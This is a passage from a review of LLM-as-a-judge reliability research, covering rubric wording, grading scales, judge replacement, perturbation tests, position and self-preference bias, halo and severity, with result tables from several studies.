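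|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 | 0.375 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| Published method | 0.541 | 0.506 | 0.369 | 0.619 | 0.670 | 0.728 |
| Rewrite | 0.570 | 0.501 | 0.389 | 0.689 | 0.647 | 0.732 |
| List | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| Disputed clauses edited | 0.646 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.735 |
| Other clauses edited | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.359 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.748 |

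On SummEval, editing the disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.069 over the original rubric (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092) and by 0.074 over the control. The choice of clauses therefore mattered. Part of the advantage over the control may come from the other clauses having less disagreement to remove.

Agreement with the experts did not change detectably (the difference in tau was −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Han and Kim did not test whether the two rubrics were equivalent, so a small gain or a somewhat larger loss remains possible. On all three datasets, the combined scores were closer to people's after edits to the other clauses than after edits to the disputed ones, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

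Rewriting a clause can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. Suppose a clause says that a summary should include only important information, and judges disagree about a summary with one minor detail. The editor might decide that any minor detail is a fault. All five judges can follow that rule, but the original raters may have tolerated one detail. The editor can't tell from the judges' disagreement how the raters read the clause. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses and a small set of human labels to decide how to rewrite them.

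The results on HealthBench and USR are weaker evidence than they may appear. On HealthBench, the procedure edited five of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the cases, and added examples to none of the five. A gain as large as SummEval's on those cases would have raised the overall alpha by about 0.01, too little for this study to detect reliably. The HealthBench result is therefore almost no evidence of whether clarifying most of the criteria would help.

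On USR, alpha rose by 0.027 (interval 0.007 to 0.047). This was less than 0.05, the smallest gain Han and Kim had decided in advance to count, and it was not significant after correction for the study's nine main tests. A small gain is still likely, but a gain as large as SummEval's is unlikely. The control's alpha was nearly the same, so the choice of clauses made little difference here.

Three of the study's five judges are Claude models, as is the model that wrote the edits. This shared model family may have made the new clauses easier for those judges to interpret in the same way.

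Some errors come from how a judge reports its verdict. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply failed this criterion because it asked follow-up questions, but then marked the criterion as met. Rephrasing such criteria positively would be an easy fix to test.

### Rubrics written by models

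A developer can also have a model write the whole rubric. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) introduced GER-Eval to study how models write and apply their own criteria. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote rubrics for SummEval, USR, HelpSteer2 and SumPubMed, a set of summaries of biomedical articles. The rubrics usually had five to eight criteria, most of which corresponded to a criterion in the human rubric. GPT-4o also proposed humour, politeness and creativity for USR, whose human rubric includes none of them.

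Siro and colleagues report correlations with human ratings only for the human-written rubrics, so their study does not show whether those rubrics or the models' own agree better with human ratings. They also measured how consistently models applied each kind of rubric, by having each model score the same texts with and without examples in the prompt and correlating the two sets of scores. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, consistency was higher with the model's own rubric in nine, higher with the human rubric in nine, and equal in two. Models were more consistent with their own rubrics in all five SummEval comparisons and less consistent in all five USR comparisons. These results do not support Siro and colleagues' conclusion that models apply their own rubrics more effectively than human ones.

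The subject of the text seems to matter more than who wrote the rubric. The models' alphas ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 when they applied a rubric written by Llama to USR. On the biomedical summaries, agreement was close to zero on most criteria, whether a model or a human wrote the rubric.

GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on USR was 0.81 overall, but only 0.32 to 0.72 on individual criteria. The overall figure probably pools criteria with different scales. "Understandable" runs from 0 to 1 and overall quality from 1 to 5, so a judge that did no more than keep its scores within each scale would already achieve a sizeable correlation.

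RAND's study did compare model-written rubrics with the originals against human scores. Dev and colleagues tested five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the original rubric in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a role for the judge.
- **Separate items:** the judge checks one required item per call.
- **Decomposition:** a model divides the rubric into weighted criteria and sub-criteria.
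- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy searches for the wording with the smallest error on synthetic examples.

The judges were Claude 3.5 Haiku and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all from 2024 or 2025. Besides the biology answers and DNA-ordering records, they scored student essays and chatbots' replies to harmful requests. The table shows the average distance between the five judges' scores and the human score, as a percentage of the scale.

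| Texts | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Separate items | Decomposition | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 12.9% | 13.5% | – | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Harmful requests | 11.9% | 45.4% | – | 25.7% | 20.5% |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | – | 21.5% |
| DNA-ordering records | 5.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | – | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the smallest average error on three of the four benchmarks. Prompt optimisation had a larger average error than the single rubric on all four, which Dev and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the synthetic examples.

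The largest failures probably involve more than poor wording. With metaprompting, four of the five judges had errors between 43.6% and 43.7% on harmful requests. With prompt optimisation, four had an error of 18.8% on the DNA-ordering records. Judges that read the texts and made their own mistakes would be unlikely to match so closely, so the new prompts may have led them to give nearly every text the same score. Where this doesn't seem to have happened, as with metaprompting on essays, the rewritten rubric did about as well as the original.

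The report's headline result, that single rubrics reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from a comparison with different and mostly older judge models, which also used a single rubric. It therefore does not measure the effect of the rubric.

Han and Kim's general rewrite likewise changed judges' agreement with people by less than 0.01 on each dataset. They contrast this with *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), in which model-written elaborations lowered agreement. This difference may be because Han and Kim told their editor not to add anything new to the criteria. None of these studies found that a model's rewrite reliably raises agreement with people, and a rewrite seems more likely to lower it when the model adds new material.

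### Scale and prompt design

The numbers on a scale can affect scores even when the criterion stays the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2, score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which falls when one rater is consistently stricter than another. People and judges agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely a rater could distinguish texts.

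The best scale varied by benchmark. On SummEval and MT-Bench, the same judge's scores also changed noticeably between scales, even after Li and colleagues converted them to a common range. Some of that change may be random, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1, which allows scores to differ between repeated runs.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026), Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human ratings fixed and varied the scale, the prompt's level of detail and the judge. They reported results for ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The judges rated the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, using a scale of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. The researchers converted every score to the 1-to-7 scale that the human raters had used.

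Most designs produced average scores close to people's, with a typical bias of 0.11 points. The main exception was toxicity on the scale from −3 to 3, where judges scored sentences 0.31 points too high on average. Judges may read 0 as "neutral" or "not toxic", but on this scale it means medium toxicity. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. Among the other scales, differences averaged only 0.07 points.

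More detailed prompts raised the alpha between judges and people from 0.910 to 0.941 on toxicity but made no difference on sentiment, where it was already 0.96. Murugadoss and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, with little gain on criteria that models already handled well. This is one of the few effects that recur across tasks and across generations of judges.

A more detailed prompt can also change the kind of mistake a judge makes. In a second experiment, the same models graded answers to 600 difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly changed with the prompt. But with the shortest prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers that they accepted, compared with 52% for the longest prompt. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that the longer prompt had made the judge stricter. The labels used to score the judges came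 partly from their own majority verdicts, so the accuracy figures are probably a little too high.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the choice of model the main source of variation. This is clearly true for the exam answers. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in model disagreed 36.5% of the time, while two that differed only in prompt detail disagreed 17.5% of the time. For toxicity, however, changing the scale shifted the average score by 0.19 points, more than the 0.15 points from changing the model. The model mainly determined whether scores were too high or too low.

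### A new judge with the same rubric

Developers often replace a judge when a newer model comes out, and scores can then change even if the rubric and the texts stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, measured this effect while keeping the main prompt fixed. It compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets with reference labels.

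Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges, and also improved results on votes from Chatbot Arena. No other step between neighbouring sizes or releases made a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Those steps could still have produced small gains, particularly on the smaller datasets.

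In three of the four datasets, the task is to pick the better of two answers, so the study has limited bearing on graded rubrics. The fourth contains 200 answers to technical questions, each labelled on a three-level scale. On that dataset, the largest Qwen3 model matched the label 53% of the time and the smallest 59.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

When two judges from other companies were included, a different model ranked first on each of the three comparison datasets. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that rankings also changed within a single task. On toxicity, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten judges under four combinations of scale and prompt, and ninth under two others. The best judge for one rubric may therefore not be the best for another, and a team that replaces its judge partway through a project needs to rescore the earlier texts before comparing results.

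## Experiments that change the text being judged

Researchers can also keep the rubric fixed and edit the text. If an edit puts a wrong date into a summary, the score for factual consistency should fall, but replacing "purchase" with "buy" should not change it. A judge has to handle both kinds of edit correctly, but most tests have checked only whether scores stay the same after harmless changes.

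Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a measure for each half of the test. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $T(x)$ the text after an edit:

$$S = \Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that leave the construct unchanged}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(T(x)) \neq J(x)] \quad \text{for edits that change the construct}$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ its sensitivity. An ideal judge scores 1 on both. Whether an edit tests invariance or sensitivity depends on the criterion. For example, rewriting a reply in formal language should not affect its score for factual consistency, but it should affect its score for tone.

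A judge that calls every text "acceptable" has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, because no edit changes its verdict. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse scores. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two measures would give each 0.5. High invariance therefore means little unless sensitivity is also measured.

### Overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. In the sentence "The method may improve forecasts in this river basin," changing "this river basin" to "all river basins" widens the claim's scope. Deleting "may" makes the claim more certain without changing its scope.

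One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then judged whether each edit made the sentence claim more, and a majority agreed that 246 of 288 did. In an early version, the checking model made this decision, and in one check it rejected all 12 strength edits. Each time it identified the change but treated it as unimportant. Selecting edits that way would have kept only those whose effect models already recognise.

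The seven judges were small or inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. The judges gave numerical grades, which the researchers turned into verdicts with a cut-off. To compare the judges fairly, they chose cut-offs that kept each judge's $S$ at 0.90 or higher. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the judges.

| Edit | What it changes | Verdict changed |
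|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Surface only | 8.4% |
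| More formal wording | Surface only | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Surface only | 2.9% |

On average, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319, so the judges ignored nearly all the harmless edits but missed about two thirds of the overstatements. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, with an $R$ of 0.561. Llama 4 Scout had an $S$ of 0.979 and an $R$ of 0.093, close to the scores of a judge that never changes its verdict.

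All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength (0.383 against 0.262 on average). The two groups' detection rates overlap, however, since judges detected missing conditions more often than a wider population. According to the paper's abstract, scope and strength also respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but Chen and colleagues did not run that experiment.

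A judge's grades may have moved even if its $R$ is low, because a cut-off strict enough to keep $S$ above 0.90 can also hide small but genuine responses, especially from an unsteady judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, repeated its own grade for the same sentence only 41% of the time. The study included none of the largest 2026 models, and the paper reports four domains without naming them. All the edits concern how much a scientific sentence claims, so the result is untested for other criteria, and a judge that overlooks a missing "may" might still catch a wrong drug dose.

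A smaller experiment in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found a similar result for health advice. Mistral-7B wrote two replies to each of 493 HealthBench conversations, one to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B, the judge, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. However, both models are small and the researchers checked the replies only qualitatively, so some of the failures may have occurred because Mistral's replies didn't satisfy or violate the criterion as intended.

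### Damaging one quality at a time

A score can also fall for the wrong reason. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) edited 1,000 texts in 18 ways, each aimed at one quality, and had language-model judges score the results on 11 criteria. Forty people checked the expected effects on a small sample. When given detailed definitions of the criteria, they agreed with the researchers' expectations 94.4% of the time.

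One of the texts summarises a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian recommends brands other than Apple, and Josh plans to call Brian after work. The table shows four ways to damage this summary. The numbers are the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, when the researchers damaged all the texts in each of these ways. Bold marks the scores that should fall.

| Damage to the summary | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
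|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes ("wantts") | **3.65** | **3.27** | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| False facts (Brian calls Apple the best brand) | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | **3.68** |
| First and last sentences swapped | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Last sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | **0.11** | 0.05 |

The summary with false facts has perfect grammar, but false facts lowered GPT-3.5's grammaticality scores by 2.78 points, nearly as much as wrong verb forms did (2.97). Swapping or deleting sentences hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores, even though people agreed that these edits harmed coherence and informativeness.

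GPT-4 Turbo lowered its scores more reliably when a change affected the criterion being judged, but it also lowered them more when the change was irrelevant to that criterion. Prometheus did worst in both cases. Telling judges to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. The judges reacted to bad grammar and contradictions even when the researchers left the criterion blank, so clearer definitions of the criteria alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

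These judges are now outdated. Chen and colleagues tested newer ones on only one construct, so we can't tell from their results whether newer judges distinguish between criteria any better. Overlap between a judge's scores for different criteria is another sign that it confuses them, and researchers can detect this overlap without editing the text.

### Length and layout

Padding should not improve a score, but it is hard to lengthen a sentence without changing what it claims. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of lengthening sentences as harmless edits. At first the model added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In a batch of 46 sentences, most annotators thought that 67.4% had changed in how much they claimed. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9%, but one of the three annotators still felt that explaining a term more precisely changed the claim.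 The annotators agreed too little on both kinds of edit, so the researchers dropped them, and the $S$ of 0.945 does not cover changes in length.

Norman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that verbosity bias has shrunk considerably since 2023, at least with the one comparison prompt they used. But the answers differed in content as well as length, so the correlation cannot show how padding an answer would affect a judge's verdict.

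In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used a model to lengthen, shorten, paraphrase and reformat the texts being judged. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did worse on student essays, which they scored from 1 to 6, than on yes-or-no criteria. On most benchmarks, their average results were lowest after layout changes, such as extra spaces or blank lines.

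These results are preliminary, with about ten texts per test. A judge also failed if its score was one level away from the expected one, or if it would have given the original essay the same wrong score. Across the essay tests, the judges' scores still correlated with the expected scores at 0.90 to 0.96.

### Labels that surface form can predict

Chen and colleagues also examined the labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained three simple predictors. One used only a text's length, another used ten counts (of digits, punctuation marks and hedging words, for instance), and the third used short sequences of characters. Guessing would pick the response labelled as better in half of pairs. The best predictor for each dataset picked it in 67.4% of pairs in MT-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench. Chen and colleagues report this range, 55% to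 67%, for five public datasets, but it comes from four, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses instead of pairs.

Controlling for length is not always enough. RewardBench was designed to prevent judges from succeeding by choosing longer answers, but the shorter answer is now correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, where the predictors did worst, includes every pair in three styles.

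These results raise the baseline for agreement. Norman and colleagues' judges reached 79% to 85% agreement on MT-Bench without ties, which is 29 to 35 points above guessing but only about 12 to 18 points above a predictor that ignores meaning. The second comparison is approximate because the two studies used different samples.

Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that high agreement is not evidence of valid evaluation. On RewardBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of labels, far more than the predictors could. Surface form can also be a legitimate sign of quality, as when a longer answer explains more. High agreement is stronger evidence than modest agreement, but it cannot show that a judge would detect a missing hedge if few pairs in the dataset differ in that way.

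The MT-Bench result also makes Norman and colleagues' figures for length harder to interpret. If length helps predict people's votes, a judge that usually agrees with those votes should show some correlation with length too.

### Order

In Norman and colleagues' test of position bias, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first answer was 0.4 percentage points away from 50%, while GPT-5.4's was 8.3 points away. Models from the same family can also differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 0.2 points away from 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 12.5 points away.

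Verdicts can be unstable even when the average is near half, because a judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. Among the 16 judges with results for individual pairs, the median judge changed its verdict when the answers were swapped in 9% of cases on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions.

Judges that score one text at a time avoid this problem, but the levels in their rubric still appear in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open-weight judges the descriptions of levels 1 to 5 in ten orders that put each level in each position equally often. A judge that responded only to the content would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, and GPT-OSS-120B chose the five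 positions about equally often.

When a single prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion to a different position also significantly changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Xu and colleagues also compared scores from the usual order of levels with scores averaged over ten orders. The top-ranked of four responses changed for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may come from ties, which averaging breaks.

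Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Averaging over a few random orders worked better. Three balanced orders improved correlation with human scores by about 70% as much as ten orders did. The improvement was mostly limited to judges with a strong bias.

### Text from the judge's own model

A judge may also favour text that its own model wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether objective criteria prevent this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (April 2026). Twelve models wrote answers and judged one another's work. IFEval's criteria are instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench's are tests that code must pass, so a program can check both.

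The researchers measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from models in other families. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The table shows six of the judges, along with results for HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective.

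| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Objective criteria did not remove self-preference, although its size varied greatly. On IFEval, only the ratios for Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench is very large partly because 97% of its verdicts there were correct. When errors are this rare, a small difference in error rates can produce a large ratio.

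A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how accurately all 12 judges assessed it. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 and 1.98 in the two hardest groups, neither clearly different from 1, so difficulty may explain much of its result. A model that misunderstood a problem when writing the code may also misunderstand it when judging the code, and grouping by difficulty cannot rule this out. The model's score would then be too high because of a repeated mistake rather than favouritism.

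On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own replies about 4.6 points out of 100 too high, after the researchers adjusted for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 extra points, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference for their own family. The reference was a majority vote of five other judges, not physicians, so GPT-5 may have been right in some of the disputed cases. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that penalise bad behaviour, and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals, than for accuracy.

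Among the open-weight judges on IFEval, self-preference was much worse when they compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria one at a time. Scoring a whole answer at once led to about as little self-preference as checking criteria. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A developer comparing GPT-5 with Claude can avoid the most obvious form of self-preference by choosing a judge from neither family.

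## Statistical analyses of judges' scores

Researchers can also look for problems in scores that judges have already given, without editing a text or a rubric. If a judge's scores on five criteria always rise and fall together, the judge may be scoring a single quality five times. If several judges agree, they may all be right, or they may be making the same mistake. Both patterns are easy to measure but hard to interpret without human ratings.

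### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studies Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions from Chatbot Arena. A judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gives an overall verdict. Each of these six judgements has five levels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which become scores from 1 to 5.

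If the judge bases its verdict on the criteria, the five criterion scores should predict it. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression. For comparison $i$, with overall verdict $o_i$ and criterion scores $f_{i1}, \dots, f_{i5}$,

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

The regression finds the weights $\beta_j$ that best predict the verdicts, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in verdicts that the criterion scores explain, so $1 - R^2$ is the unexplained share. A second version of the equation adds squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combines criteria in a more complicated way. The table shows the share that neither version explains.

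| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained share of the variance as the judge departing from the schema. This interpretation is too strong, because their prompt tells the judge to reconsider the weight of each criterion for every question, while the regression assumes fixed weights. Suppose a judge bases its verdict only on correctness for maths questions and only on style for poems. If there are equal numbers of each and the two scores are unrelated, the regression leaves 50% of the variance unexplained, even though the judge has followed its instructions.

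Failed outputs also add noise, because the software recorded a tie when it could not find a score in a judge's output. This happened for about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the runs without reasoning, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Failures cannot be the whole explanation, however, because in one set of runs QwQ-32B failed less than 1% of the time and more than half the variance was still unexplained.

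The study's other main result is that the judges' scores for most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. This figure could describe scores for single answers or average scores for whole models. If scores for single answers correlate at 0.93, changing the weights hardly changes the verdict. In the example of maths questions and poems, the unexplained share would fall from 50% to 3.5%, so most of the variance in the table would be real inconsistency. If the figure describes models' averages, scores for single answers may differ much more between criteria, and changing weights could explain more of the variance.

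As its last step, Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which give each model one number based on its wins and losses. After this step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in overall ratings. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ratings hide the judges' inconsistency. Averaging over 500 questions does hide it, but it also reduces random error, as in any comparison of whole systems. If each model supplies one data point, the near-perfect fit is also weak evidence, because each set contained only about a dozen models. The longer equation has 20 terms, so it would fit a dozen points perfectly whatever the ratings were.

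All four judges are now old, and the result comes from one benchmark and one prompt. But the method is still useful for any schema that includes both criterion scores and an overall score, if the weights are fixed or the regression is run separately for each type of question.

### Confusion or real overlap

High correlations between criteria do not show that a judge confuses them, because good qualities often occur together. For example, Feuer and colleagues' first set of models included both OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and versions of GPT-4. OPT-125M's answers were probably worse on correctness, completeness and style, so an accurate judge would give it low scores on all three.

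In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, using a rubric with five criteria worth 200 points each. The average correlation between criteria was 0.64 in the human scores and ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges. By this measure, some judges separated the criteria better than people did and others worse.

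To separate halo from real overlap, Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for studying human examiners. In its basic form, the model predicts how likely a rater $r$ is to give text $i$ the score $c + 1$ instead of $c$ on criterion $d$:

$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the text, $\rho_r$ the severity of the rater, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of the criterion, and $\tau_c$ the difficulty of moving from one score to the next. A residual is the actual score minus the score the model predicts. If a judge's residuals for grammar and argument are both positive on the same essays, the judge has scored those essays too high on both criteria, which suggests halo. The average correlation between residuals, or residual halo, ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges, with a mean of 0.26.

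Sunkavalli set out the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. One planned test compared the judges with trained human raters, using two sets of English essays from ASAP, a 2012 essay-scoring competition. The human raters' average was 0.15, so the judges appeared to show more halo. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on one rubric, while the people had scored English essays on others. In a follow-up, judges scored the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria. When Sunkavalli fitted a single statistical model to both groups' scores, the judges showed less halo than the people.

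| Residual halo | ASAP set 7 | ASAP set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, model fitted to human scores only | 0.00–0.07 | 0.26 |
| Human raters, model fitted to people and judges together | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| Judges, model fitted to people and judges together | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |

The first two rows use the same human scores but different estimates of each essay's quality. When the model includes only two people, one person's general impression of an essay strongly affects its estimated quality, and the model subtracts much of that impression before measuring halo. When eleven judges are added, the estimate mostly reflects the judges' view, so a person's different impression stays in the residuals and looks like halo. This is the most likely explanation, and it means that the second comparison favours the judges much as the first favoured the people. Sunkavalli leaves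 open whether people or judges show more halo.

When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, their median residual halo on the same essays fell from 0.31 to 0.16. If the correlation had come entirely from real overlap between the criteria, separating the calls should not have lowered it.

### Severity and new versions

Differences in severity were easier to establish than differences in halo. On the Portuguese essays, which were scored from 0 to 1,000, the judges' average totals ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

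The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays, and nothing is known about the individual raters, so a judge that differs from them is not necessarily wrong. The 219-point spread between the judges does not depend on those scores. The English essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained raters scored each one. Those raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will tend to have a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of severity, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times larger among the judges.

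Severity matters most when a score decides whether someone passes. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite would have failed 56% of all the Portuguese essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass.

Adding a fixed number of points may not correct a severe judge, because severity can vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, because some essays with the highest human scores got them by luck, and a second rater would usually score those lower. Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by grouping them by one human rater's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but showed no such effect on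 the third and the opposite effect on the fourth.

The audit also included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows how their results on the Portuguese essays changed.

| Old and new judge | Points above or below human scores | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
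| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

All five changes in severity were statistically significant. The correlation never fell, so a developer who monitored only the correlation would not have noticed that the move to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. Kappa dropped clearly with that move. The data did not support Sunkavalli's prediction that new versions would change severity without changing kappa.

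Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have been enough to detect four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest shift, between the two Opus models, would have required about 100 essays.

These figures depend on the prompt as well as the model. Rewording the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English one changed the order considerably (0.56).

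### Which texts are hard to judge

Severity and correlation describe a judge's scores as a whole. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and judges also have trouble with the same texts. They had 17 open-weight models (0.8 to 14 billion parameters) score the 1,600 SummEval summaries on all four criteria. They then fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the eight human raters' scores and another to the 17 judges' scores.

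Residual hardness is the average absolute difference between the scores the statistical model predicts and the scores raters give, for one summary on one criterion. Suppose the model predicts a coherence score of 4 from each of three raters, who actually give 5, 4 and 2. The differences are 1, 0 and 2, so the residual hardness is 1. The measure already accounts for strict raters and difficult criteria.

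People and judges agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a Spearman correlation of 0.37 between the two models' quality estimates. They hardly agreed about which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.09. When only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges were included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the correlation for hardness stayed at 0.09.

Cong and colleagues called a case hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that group of raters. The two groups differed most on consistency and coherence.

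| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
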